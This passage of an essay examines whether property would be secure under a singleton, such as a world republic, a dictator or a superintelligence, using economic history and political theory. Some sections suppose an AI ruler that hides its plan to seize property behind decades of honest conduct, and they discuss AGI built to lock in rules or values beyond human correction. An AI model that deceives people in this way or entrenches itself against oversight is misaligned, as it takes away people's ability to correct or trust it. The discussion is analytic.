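A government strong enough to protect a farmer's field from raiders is also strong enough to confiscate it. The political scientist Barry Weingast called this the fundamental political dilemma of an economic system. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1992), he looked for a solution in limited government, meaning a state whose institutions hold it to its promises. But many rulers who faced few legal limits have left most of their subjects' property alone for long periods. Economists explain this mainly by what a ruler would lose by taking it, and a singleton might have much less to lose.

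### A bandit who settles down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, used China in the 1920s to explain why people might prefer a thief who stays to one who soon leaves. Warlords ruled much of the country at the time. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

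A bandit who is moving on tomorrow has no reason to leave anything behind. If every bandit behaves like this, people stop producing things that bandits can carry off, and there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can take a share every year, and he gets more if his victims have a reason to work. So he taxes them instead of plundering them, and he protects them from other thieves. He may also build roads. If he collects a third of any extra income, he gains from spending more on roads as long as each additional dollar adds more than three dollars to the country's income. Olson compared this "stationary bandit" to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

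Suppose the farmers of a district produce crops worth 100 a year when the ruler takes 40%. If he took 60%, they would plant less, and if the harvest fell to 60 he would collect only 36. If he took 30%, the harvest might rise to 115, but he would collect only 34.5. A selfish ruler with these choices takes 40%. This is moderate only compared with plunder, because he stops where taking a larger share would bring in less. Olson thought the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had taxed about this heavily.

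A selfish majority in a democracy would tax less than a selfish king, because its members also earn a living. Suppose revenue is highest at a tax rate of one-third. At that rate, the last dollar of tax lowers national income by three dollars. A king gains the dollar and loses a dollar of tax on the missing income, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the national income also loses a dollar in earnings, so it prefers a lower rate. This is a reason to prefer a world republic to a world dictatorship, provided that a broad majority really governs the republic. A lobby whose members earn only 1% of national income has reason to keep taking until each extra dollar it wins costs society a hundred dollars.

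### When seizure pays

The ruler of the farming district could instead take the whole crop, worth 100, along with the land and the tools. Suppose the farmers then give up and the district never produces anything again. Let *d* be the weight he gives to next year's income compared with this year's, so that 40 next year is worth 40*d* to him now and 40 the year after is worth 40*d*². If he keeps taxing, his income is worth 40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + … = 40/(1 − *d*) to him now. Seizure gives him 100 once. He does at least as well by taxing if *d* is 0.6 or more.

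Most people are more patient than that. Someone who discounts the future at about 5% a year has a *d* of 0.95. But a ruler's *d* also depends on whether he expects to stay in power. If his *d* would otherwise be 0.95 but he sees a 40% chance of losing his throne within the year, it falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and he seizes the crop. Olson wrote that a ruler with no reason to consider the future turns back into a roving bandit. He thought subjects who shouted "long live the king" had good reason to mean it. He saw a similar advantage in hereditary monarchy, because a king who cares about his heirs looks further ahead.

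The ruler may also be able to use what he seizes without the help of the people he took it from. Suppose he can earn *w* a year from it, starting next year. Seizure is then worth 100 + *dw*/(1 − *d*), and he refrains only if *d* is at least 60/(100 − *w*). The last column of the table applies this to a ruler whose *d* would be 0.95 if he were sure of staying in power.

| Yearly income from the seized assets (*w*) | Lowest *d* at which the ruler refrains | Highest yearly chance of losing power at which he still refrains |
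|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.86 | 10% |
| 35 | 0.92 | 3% |
| 40 or more | none | none |

If *w* is 40 or more, even the most patient ruler has no financial reason to spare the farmers. He would earn at least as much each year without them as he now collects in tax, and he would have the 100 as well.

When Henry VIII took the lands of the English monasteries between 1536 and 1541, he could remove the owners without losing the harvest. Tenants farmed much of that land, and they could pay their rent to the Crown or to whoever bought the land from it. An owner who works her own land has more protection, because a ruler who drives her out loses her work unless he can find someone else to do it.

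A singleton that expected to last forever might have a *d* very close to 1. The one-time gain of 100 would hardly matter, and it would mostly compare the 40 it collected each year with *w*. That is good for the farmer as long as nobody else can farm her field cheaply. If machines could farm it and leave the singleton more than 40 a year, a singleton that cared only about income would take the field, however far ahead it looked.

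### A ruler can be too strong for his own good

In the calculation, the farmers stop working after a seizure, but they might also stop beforehand if they expected one. Acemoglu (2005) models this problem in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*. Each year citizens decide how much to invest, and then the ruler sets the tax. Because the investment has already been made, only the citizens' ability to hide their output limits him. They lose a fraction δ of whatever they hide, so they hide everything if the tax rate is above δ and nothing if it is below. The ruler therefore sets the rate at δ. The citizens foresee this and invest less the higher δ is.

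The ruler also decides how much to spend on public goods such as roads, which make next year's investments more productive. He spends only because he can tax the extra output. Output is zero if δ is 0, because he can collect nothing and so builds nothing, and also if δ is 1, because he takes everything and so nobody invests.

The table uses Acemoglu's formulas to show what happens in between, assuming that public goods and private investment matter equally to production and that the cost of public goods rises with the square of their level.

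| Highest tax rate the ruler can collect (δ) | Output (highest possible = 100) | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 55 | 5 |
| 25% | 95 | 24 |
| 33% | 100 | 33 |
| 50% | 84 | 42 |
| 75% | 32 | 24 |
| 90% | 6 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, citizens are best off when δ is 25%, and the ruler is best off when it is 50%. Above 50%, extra power makes the ruler poorer. A singleton that could count every sack of grain would have a δ close to 100%, so in this model its subjects would produce almost nothing for it to tax.

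Olson's ruler avoids this trap because he can settle on a tax rate and keep to it. In Acemoglu's model, people respond only to the current state of the economy, so the ruler's past restraint or plunder doesn't affect how much they trust him. If citizens remember how he has behaved and stop investing after a seizure, a patient ruler again has a reason to hold back. But they still have to believe that he will, and Olson accepted that nobody can fully rely on an autocrat's promise, because the autocrat can overrule any judge in the country.

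In a second version of the model, citizens can replace the ruler, though this is harder in some years than in others. They are more likely to do it when taxes are high, so he keeps taxes down. But a ruler who may be gone next year has less reason to build roads. Acemoglu also describes an arrangement in which citizens accept high taxes as long as the government spends enough of the money on public goods, and remove it if it doesn't. This requires trust, and patience on both sides, and he thinks it fits the rich democracies best. A democratic world republic could work this way. A dictator whom nobody could remove would have good reason to build roads for the farmer, but he wouldn't need to keep her taxes down to stay in power.

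### English kings and their lenders

The best-known historical evidence comes from government borrowing. Lenders lose money if a ruler breaks his word, so the terms they offer reflect how far they trust him. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, compared the English Crown's borrowing before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gave James II's throne to William and Mary and took firmer control of taxation.

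The early Stuart kings got most of their loans by threat. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the interest at the end of the year but refused to repay the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and did not repay the lenders until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety, and many of the merchants went bankrupt.

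After England's Glorious Revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688, or 2–3% of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40%. The interest rate fell from 14% on the government's first long-term loan, in 1693, to 3% on one in 1731. North and Weingast concluded that lenders offered more money at lower rates because they now expected the government to keep its promises. They thought these limits on the Crown had also made private property more secure.

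Other economic historians dispute this. If property had just become safer in 1688, one would expect the returns that private owners earned on their assets to fall, but Gregory Clark found no sudden fall. He concluded that private property in England had been secure since at least 1600, and he thought the heavier taxes that followed the revolution had hurt the economy. Sussman and Yafeh, in another paper called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability during much of the eighteenth century. Cox (2012) responded to such criticism in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* by identifying different constitutional reforms from those North and Weingast had stressed.

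These findings conflict less than they seem to, because lending to a king was much riskier than owning a field. The Stuarts cheated their lenders and sold monopolies in trades such as soap and starch, but Clark could still be right that ordinary land was safe. North and Weingast point out that the most attractive trades to monopolize were profitable ones whose members did not support the king. Farmers might therefore have had little to fear even when the king took wealth from merchants.

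English landowners also had means of resistance that a singleton's subjects would lack. The Crown had no standing army to put down the first uprising against Charles I, and North and Weingast think his opponents would probably have failed against one. The safety of English farms under the Stuarts is therefore weak evidence about how a ruler with overwhelming force would treat property.

Spain's kings, whom historians call absolute, may have been unable to take very much, so Spain is a less useful contrast with England than it once seemed. North and Weingast treated it as an absolutist state that lacked constraints comparable to England's and whose economy suffered for it. Irigoin and Grafe (2012), in *Bounded Leviathan*, argue that Spanish kings used little coercion, and that strong legal protection kept them from using more, even though more coercion would have improved their finances. Henriques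 and Palma, in *Comparative European Institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385–1800?*, compared how often parliaments met, how often rulers debased the coinage or imposed extraordinary taxes, and what governments paid to borrow. They found no evidence that Spanish and Portuguese institutions were worse than England's before the English Civil War.

### Lenders whom the king could replace

Jewish lenders in medieval England had much less protection than landowners. They depended on the king for what protection they had, because the law treated them and their goods as his. When Aaron of Lincoln, one of the richest men in the country, died in 1186, the Crown took over his estate, including about £15,000 that people owed him. Kings behaved roughly like Olson's settled bandit: they taxed the community heavily, but they also ran an office that recorded its loans and helped to enforce them, because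 they collected part of the proceeds.

In 1275 Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest, and in 1290 he expelled them from England and confiscated their houses and the debts still owed to them. North and Weingast link the confiscation to the arrival of a second, larger source of funds, Italian merchants, who had begun to operate on a bigger scale. In the calculation, *w* had risen. They see the same pattern in Philip IV of France's seizure of the Templars' wealth. But replacement lenders only partly explain what happened in England. Decades of heavy taxation had left the Jewish community with much less to tax, hostility to Jews was widespread, and Parliament granted Edward a very large tax in the year he expelled them.

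Edward also seized the English assets of his own Italian bankers, the Riccardi of Lucca, when war broke out with France in 1294. North and Weingast note that early modern rulers often broke their promises during major wars. A king at risk of losing everything needs money most, but he gives little weight to future loans and so has the least reason to protect his reputation.

### Absolute rule and time in office

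In *Princes and Merchants* (1993), the economists Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer classified regions of western Europe between 1000 and 1800 by whether an absolutist prince ruled them, and used city growth as a rough measure of commerce. A region under such a prince lost about 100,000 city dwellers per century relative to a region without one. De Long and Shleifer suggested that princes set taxes to maximise their revenue, while other governments cared more about general prosperity.

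The result fits Olson's theory, but cities also grow and shrink for other reasons, such as shifts in trade routes, and the study did not count seizures. Heavy taxation may also be the wrong explanation. Acemoglu reports that in the 1990s, governments under tighter constraints collected a larger share of national income than others did. Merchants may mind a high tax less if they can predict it and get something in return.

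Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson tested the prediction about patience more directly in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). They compared countries in the late twentieth century, using measures such as the share of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than as cash, since people who distrust the courts and the government tend to hold cash. Property and contract rights were better under autocrats who had been in power longer and in democracies that had lasted longer. But a ruler's time in power is an imperfect guide to how long the ruler expects to stay, and rulers who leave property alone may last longer because they make fewer enemies.

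Some dictators have presided over rapid growth. General Park ran a highly authoritarian government in South Korea and supported the country's large business groups, as long as they did not threaten his power. But Olson thought that such growth lasts for only one or two dictators. He wrote that there had never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property and contracts. He attributed this partly to uncertainty over who will rule next, since an autocracy has no independent power that can settle the succession. A superintelligence might never need a successor, so this part of the historical record may not apply to it.

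### Government by opinion

A king who wants to seize a farmer's land has to send someone to do it. Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that every government, even the most despotic, therefore rests on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". A tyrant can do little by his own physical strength, so people who fear him are really afraid of everyone they think will obey him.

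Hume listed three opinions that support a government: that it serves its people, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. On this account, property helps support governments as well as depending on them. An official who believes that a field belongs to a farmer will be more reluctant to take it, and a ruler who offends that belief too often weakens his own position.

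But opinion can protect owners as a group without protecting each of them. Hume wrote that the sultan was master of any individual's life and fortune but his subjects would not let him impose new taxes, while a king of France could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack individuals' lives and fortunes. The ruler also does not need everyone's good opinion. Hume thought a government was very secure if the people "who have the force in their hands" believed in its benefits.

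### Which restraints a singleton would lack

The table applies the restraints on past rulers to three kinds of singleton.

| Restraint | Democratic world republic | Dictator with a robotic army | Self-sufficient superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for subjects' work | Present | Present until machines can replace them | Absent |
| Reliance on soldiers and officials | Present | Mostly absent | Absent |
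| Rival states | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escape abroad | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Revolt | Unlikely to succeed, but voters can change the government | Cannot succeed | Cannot succeed |

Losing rival states would both help and hurt property owners. *The fundamental Coase of development* argues that competition between jurisdictions helped produce effective states in western Europe and can keep governments from becoming predatory. Olson observes that capital still flees from dictatorships to stable democracies, even though returns there are modest. But rival states also fight wars, which gave English kings their most urgent reasons to seize property and made them care less about the future. A singleton's subjects would have nowhere else to send their money, but their ruler would be less likely to become desperate enough to take it.

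A world republic could preserve some of this competition by letting its provinces set their own taxes and compete for residents. Weingast thought federalism had protected markets in eighteenth-century England and later in the United States. Competition between provinces would help only while the central government left them alone. The farmer would gain less from it than a banker, because she could not take her field with her to another province.

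Losing the threat of revolt as a check on rulers may matter less than it appears. Olson argued that people rarely overthrow a ruler just because they would be better off without him, since each rebel bears the full risk and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Dictators have survived while inflicting terrible suffering, and those who fall often do so for other reasons, such as a disputed succession. Revolt did matter in England, where North and Weingast think the removal of Charles I and James II warned later monarchs against misrule. But the fear of losing power can also lead a ruler to plunder, as the calculation shows, and a secure dictator would not have that fear.

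Owners should therefore worry most about losing the restraints that come from a ruler's need for people's work and for their obedience. A dictator whose robots could fight but not farm would still have Olson's reasons to tax the farmer instead of ruining her. If his robots could farm but not fight, he would still have to keep the support of his soldiers, many of whose families might own farms. If they could do both, the farm would be safe only if he had some other reason not to seize it.

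Bostrom's leaderless singleton, a moral code that everyone follows, is at the opposite extreme. It would rest entirely on opinion, so its followers could take the farmer's field only if enough of them thought it right.

A singleton's subjects would know that nothing could stop it from taking their harvest, so they might plant less. If it still needed their work, it could lose a good deal of revenue this way even if it never intended to seize anything. It would therefore gain from a credible limit on its own power.

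## Whether a supreme power can bind itself

A singleton that wanted its subjects to plant more could promise never to take a field without paying for it. The promise would help only if it were a credible commitment, meaning one that others can rely on because the singleton will be unable or unwilling to break it. Weingast's dilemma is that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. The dilemma is worst under a singleton, because there is nobody above or beside it to hold it to its word.

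### Hobbes on promises to oneself

Hobbes thought that no supreme power could bind itself by law. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, he argued that a sovereign who makes and repeals laws can escape any law that troubles him by repealing it. The sovereign is therefore free even before he repeals the law, because "he is free that can be free when he will". Hobbes also argued that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", since whoever can bind can also release.

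He applied the same reasoning to old customs and conquered provinces. A custom has the force of law only while the sovereign stays silent about it, and a conqueror who lets a province keep its old laws makes them his own. So if the farmer's family had held her field for 300 years under several governments, her title would still depend entirely on the present government.

The argument assumes that the sovereign keeps the power to repeal laws. If he gave up that power irrevocably, he could no longer free himself from them at will. Hobbes would answer that a ruler who loses this power to someone else has stopped being sovereign. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he also argues that any judge set over the sovereign would need another judge above it, and so on without end.

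Even if this is right, it covers only promisers who are *unable* to break their word. People rely every day on promises that the other person could easily break but almost certainly won't.

### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Subjects might try to buy a ruler's restraint, but such bargains often fail because no one can enforce them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain their way to the most productive outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. By the same logic, a ruler and his subjects should agree on whatever policies create the most wealth and then share the gains. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains that private bargains work because a state enforces them, whereas no outside agency has the force to hold the state to a bargain of its own.

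Rulers and citizens both have difficulty binding themselves. A ruler who keeps his power cannot credibly promise not to use it later. If he gave it up in return for a pension, he could no longer make the citizens pay. A singleton would have the same reason to refuse if its subjects offered it a tenth of every future harvest to abdicate.

In Acemoglu's model, as in his later one of weak and strong states, citizens invest before the ruler taxes them. Here they can avoid the tax by switching to hidden production, which yields less. Suppose the farmer can grow crops worth 100 in the open with effort she values at 50, while a hidden plot would leave her with 25 after subtracting her effort. Both she and the ruler would be better off if she farmed openly and paid a tax of less than 25 a year. But if neither lets past conduct affect what they do next, the ruler takes the whole of any crop he finds.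 She therefore hides her production, and he gets nothing.

The farmer's memory of a seizure can partly replace a contract. If she would hide forever after one seizure, the ruler faces the settled bandit's choice, which here is to take 100 once or 25 every year. He keeps his word if he values next year's income at 75% or more of this year's. A less patient ruler would be too tempted by a good harvest, so the farmer has to grow less. At 72%, the largest crop she can safely grow is worth about 86, and below about 71% she hides everything. This is why Acemoglu thinks a ruler may need taxes that discourage investment, even when he could raise the same money without discouraging it.

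Citizens are in a stronger position if they can remove a ruler who steals. If an ousted ruler loses what he has just seized, and the citizens lose little by ousting him, an 11% chance of success is enough to make the ruler at 72% leave the full crop of 100 alone. Citizens have no chance of removing a singleton, and the farmer's threat to hide her crop would restrain it only while it needed the crop.

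### Myerson's court

Rulers have nevertheless made promises that people believed. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) explains how an autocrat can make such promises without a constitution or an outside enforcer.

He imagines an island that yields its ruler 90 a year. A leader wins the island by defeating the current ruler in battle, and must then defeat challengers, who arrive at random about once every five years. The leader needs captains to fight for him. Each battle costs a captain 5, and captains fight only for a share of the island's later income. Once the leader has won, he would like to stop paying them.

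If every captain deals with the leader separately, only the captain he cheats will desert him. Myerson calls such a leader absolute. The captains can do better by meeting at a court, where they all learn how he treats each of them. A weak court can only refuse to fight for him next time, while a strong court can depose him at once.

In Myerson's example, rivals bring 30 captains each. To match them, the leader must promise his own 30 captains 2.5 a year each, a total of 75 out of his yearly income of 90. Keeping that promise is worth 100 to him, allowing for the battles he may lose and discounting the future at 5% a year. If he breaks it under a weak court, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and the captains can work this out, so none of them joins him. Under a strong court he would lose the island immediately, so cheating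 is worth nothing and the captains believe him. A leader who lets his supporters depose him can therefore raise an army that an absolute leader cannot.

The farmer is not a captain, and a court may not care if the ruler robs people outside it. But Myerson points out that captains may treat a breach of some wider law as a sign that they will be next. He traces the English common law partly to Henry II's need, around 1160, to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that they would be treated equally. The common law's protection later spread to other people.

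A weak court has influence only because the leader will need his captains again. Myerson proves an upper limit on the share of revenue that a leader with a weak court can credibly promise. The table shows this limit for a leader who is sure to win every battle, using Myerson's discount rate.

| Average time between challengers | Largest share of revenue the leader can credibly promise |
|---|---|
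| 5 years | 80% |
| 20 years | 50% |
| 100 years | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 2% |
| No challenger ever comes | 0% |

A singleton is in the last row. A strong court could itself depose the ruler without waiting for a challenger. But a ruler whom a separate court could depose would not be a singleton, so the court would have to be part of the singleton.

Myerson accepts that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, sowing suspicion so that nobody could coordinate against them. He regards such tyrants as exceptions whose early supporters must have misjudged them. Someone trying to found a singleton would need supporters only until it was in place. The engineers, investors or soldiers who helped should expect every promise made to them to lapse at that point, unless they had already built a way to enforce it into the system taking power.

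### Dividing the supreme power

A world republic could give lawmaking, judging and enforcement to separate offices, each with some hold over the others. Bostrom allows for this, since a singleton "need not be monolithic". Hobbes scorned such arrangements, writing that anyone with a right to dissolve a parliament also has a right "to control their controllings". His point implies that power is really divided only if no office can dismiss, bypass or rebuild the others. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a modern dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens people who might challenge him.

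Officials can restrain a ruler even if they have no power base of their own. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model administrators who receive illegal orders and fear punishment after the ruler loses power. They carry out such orders slowly, so the ruler may prefer a legal policy that they carry out well to an illegal one that they carry out badly. Because the administrators also have to coordinate with one another, the same legal limit may hold in one government and fail in another. A perpetually stable singleton would remove the administrators' fear of later punishment, and machine administrators would not have that fear unless someone designed them to.

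Designers might instead build robots that evict an owner only if an assembly and a court both approve the order. No single office could then take the farmer's field. The republic as a whole still could, so Hobbes's argument holds at that level. Suppose three offices must agree, and each would approve one wrongful seizure in ten. If they err independently, all three would approve one wrongful seizure in a thousand. If they all rely on copies of the same AI, they could approve as many as one in ten.

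The group sharing power might also shrink over time. In Myerson's example of an oligarchy, members share the island's income equally. Each new member reduces everyone else's share, so the oligarchs settle on 18 members, where a single leader would recruit 30 captains. If challengers come less than once in 20 years, the oligarchs always want a smaller group than their rivals have, however small that is. The members of a singleton with no rivals would have the same motive to push one another out and even less reason not to act on it.

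### A singleton that wants to keep its word

A singleton might be able to break its promises but never want to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state of society that nobody can leave. In some of the most important cases, he writes, the people in power could change things but won't.

The farmer could rely on this only if the singleton's wishes were stable, and human governments change theirs. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* that some past governments would have made features of their societies permanent if they could have. They failed partly because powerful people age and die, and much changes when their successors take over. An AI need not age or hand over power. *What is lock in* cites the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under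 which a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a human) has locked in its values if they do not change over time.

The singleton's reason for keeping its promise also matters. If it respects property because farmers then plant more, it will stop when machines can do the planting. Its promise would last only if it cared about keeping the rule for its own sake. It would then also have a reason to keep itself from losing that concern, because losing it would lead to broken promises.

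A singleton's subjects would find it hard to tell whether it meant to keep its promises. One that planned to seize every field in 50 years could make the same promises as an honest one and behave identically for 49 years. People might examine an AI's workings before it took power, but afterwards they would see only what it let them see. They would therefore have to settle its aims in advance, as AI companies attempt to do on a small scale with written specifications for their models.

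### A machine that nobody can alter

The remaining possibility is to hand enforcement to something the ruler cannot control. MacAskill suggests that a dominant power might train an AGI to understand a constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. The power would then build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI, and would store copies of the AGI in many places. Someone would periodically restart the original version to check that later ones had not strayed from it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution means.

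Suppose a world dictator sets up such a machine and orders it to return any field he seizes. How well the order protects the farmer depends on who can alter the machine.

| Who can alter the machine | Who is supreme | What protects the farmer from the dictator |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | The dictator | His own restraint |
| A council of engineers | The council | The council, for as long as it chooses |
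| Nobody | The machine and its rules | The rules, as the machine reads them |

In the last row, the dictator has abdicated rather than bound himself while remaining supreme. The rules and the machine that enforces them now fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because nobody can threaten or overrule them. A treaty that every country's robots obeyed would fit it too. Adding a second machine to guard the first would only raise the same question about the second.

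So Hobbes was right that nobody can be both supreme and subject to an enforcer. This is a problem for a dictator who wants to be trusted while keeping final authority. It matters less to the farmer, who wants to keep her field and can accept a dictator who has given up his power to take it. She needs to know what the rules are and how the machine will apply them.

How the machine applies the rules matters as much as their wording. Hobbes warned that an interpreter can twist a law against the sovereign's meaning, "by which means the interpreter becomes the legislator", and that commentaries on the law need commentaries of their own. A rule against taking land without fair payment would barely protect the farmer if the machine decided that a penny was fair. Writing the price into the rule would remove that discretion, but the price would soon be out of date.

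### How long such a machine might last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could let institutions pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument is about feasibility, and they do not predict that anyone will do this.

Preserving the text of a rule is the easy part. Suppose each stored copy has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an error at a given point, and machines compare the copies annually and keep the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and with five, about once in 100 million. If the copies are also far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack can destroy them all.

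Text alone leaves gaps, because nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, which could judge cases that the original lawmakers never considered. A stored mind could decide, for instance, whether a drone hovering over the farmer's field was trespassing.

The harder problem is that an AI that keeps learning may come to want something else. Error correction cannot prevent this, since it only ensures that a computer processes information correctly. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting an untouched copy for important decisions, giving several copies the evidence in different orders, and having less exposed systems supervise more exposed ones. They think these measures would more likely than not remove internal drift for practical purposes, though they are less sure of this than of the storage. The measures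 work best against random changes. If the original AI would fall for a particular bad argument about ownership, every restored copy would probably fall for it too. A cautious institution could forbid the inquiries that lead to such arguments or, at the extreme, halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

All this requires people to build an AGI that reliably has the goal they intended, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an AGI of roughly human ability would be enough, and that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors.

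In discussing outside threats, Finnveden and colleagues assume a singleton, an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that it could keep its position by watching for dangerous weapons and for people leaving to found rival powers in space, though an alien civilisation might still upset it. Human regimes have been much less durable, but ageing is only a small part of the reason. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would have ruled for only about four more years without ageing. Invasions and coups also bring rulers down, and a dominant institution run by loyal machines would not have to fear either.

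MacAskill later added that the arrangement need not be secure from the start. A world government that could count on 10 years in power might use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The same process could entrench a property law, if each generation of enforcers made the law harder to overturn. Lock-in might therefore become irreversible before anyone had built a machine capable of enforcing a rule forever.

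### The price of a rule that nobody can break

An unbreakable rule cannot be corrected, and property law has often needed correction. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves, whom the law treated as property. That bar expired after about 20 years, but a machine could enforce a similar one indefinitely. If a machine had been enforcing Australian property law as a judge interpreted it in 1971, the High Court could not have recognised native title in 1992.

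Bostrom notes that when one state adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies show reformers what is possible. A singleton would lack these ways of recovering. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger.

Finnveden and colleagues propose institutions that resist every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But whoever controls the vote can abolish property, which again raises the question of who is supreme. Suppose a new property law has a one in ten chance of containing a grave mistake. If nobody can alter the law, any such mistake is permanent. Now suppose instead that a majority can alter it, and that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a majority abolishes private property. The chance that this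 happens at least once is about 10% within a century and 63% within 1,000 years, but a later majority could restore private property.

A long delay would give owners some of the benefits of both. If every change to the farmer's title took 20 years to come into force, she could always count on at least 20 more harvests. To a buyer who discounts future income at 4% a year, those harvests are worth 54% of the price of land that is certain to stay in private hands. The delay itself would have to be impossible to shorten. But choosing the wrong number of years would do much less harm than permanently fixing the wrong rules about what people can own.

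## Contracts under a singleton and claims made before it

Much of what people own consists of promises. The farmer may have sold next year's wheat to a mill in advance, borrowed from a bank against her land, and put her savings into shares. A singleton could enforce a contract between two of its subjects more reliably than any court, but it could as easily void the contract or rewrite its terms. If it broke a contract of its own, the other party would have no remedy. Shares, debts and other claims from before it came to power would have value only if it chose to recognise them.

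### Contracts between subjects

Suppose the farmer promises the mill 100 tonnes of wheat at £200 a tonne, and by harvest the market price is £250. She can gain £5,000 by selling to someone else. If suing her would cost the mill £6,000 it couldn't recover, it won't sue, and a mill that foresees this may not offer the contract. A singleton that noticed the breach at once and moved £5,000 from her account to the mill's would remove her incentive to break the contract.

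Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to keep, because it could catch cheats sooner and because an AI may be easier to commit to a policy than a human is. They were thinking mainly of tax treaties between countries, but the same abilities would help the mill. They also expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Landowners once used entails for a similar purpose. An entail fixed who would inherit an estate and kept each heir from selling it. Most Western countries abolished entails one or two centuries ago. A singleton could enforce them for a million years, or it could quickly abolish them all.

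Legislatures already rewrite private contracts when they think the need is great enough. Many American loans once had a clause that let the lender demand repayment in gold or its equivalent. Congress voided these clauses in 1933, and the government then raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. If the clauses had still applied, borrowers would have had to repay about 69% more dollars than they had borrowed. The Supreme Court upheld the law for private contracts in 1935. The law probably saved many borrowers from bankruptcy, at their lenders' expense.

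A singleton's power to do this would matter most for long contracts. As with seizure, a small yearly risk would hardly affect the sale of next year's wheat, but it could make a 99-year lease unlikely to run its full term unchanged.

### Contracts with the singleton

John Perry owned a $10,000 United States government bond with a gold clause and sued the government for nearly $17,000. The Supreme Court agreed that Congress had no right to break the government's own promise, but it awarded him nothing extra because he had not shown that he was worse off. Later that year Congress withdrew the government's consent to be sued over such clauses. In England, courts still cannot seize Crown property to satisfy a judgment. Governments in both countries usually pay what they owe because officials obey the law and because a default would lose them votes and future loans.

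A world republic could let its own courts hear claims against it in the same way. A dictator or superintelligence might see no reason to. Asking for payment in advance, as sellers normally do with an unreliable customer, would not help the farmer much, since a singleton could take the money back. A contract with it would protect her no better than her title to the field does. She would at least learn from the contract what the singleton intended, and a singleton that still needed her wheat would have some reason to keep its word. If she broke the contract, the singleton could collect from her at once.

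### Debts and promises from an earlier order

New rulers have treated old debts in very different ways. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918. French savers had bought a large part of them, and bondholders got back a small fraction of the money only in the 1990s, when Russia wanted to borrow abroad again. The United States Constitution, by contrast, made debts from before its adoption as valid as they had been under the previous government. The new republic also needed lenders. A singleton would have no foreign lenders, so it would lack this reason to honor earlier debts.

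Shares and bonds would be less secure than land under a new ruler. A farmer is already on her field when the ruler arrives, and somebody has to evict her. A shareholder has only an entry in a register and a claim on a company that exists because some legal system recognises it, and the ruler can cancel both by ignoring them. Lermen's description of property rights as entries in government databases therefore fits shares much better than land.

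Promises to share profits can fail even without a change of ruler. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit arm. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Alexander, 2025) suggests that the plan was plausibly to distribute most of the proceeds of superintelligence as a basic income. At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced plans to change this structure, and a restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap, reducing the public's claim on the profits despite oversight by courts and regulators. Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to modify the agreement it had made with them that month.

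### The case for shares that buy galaxies

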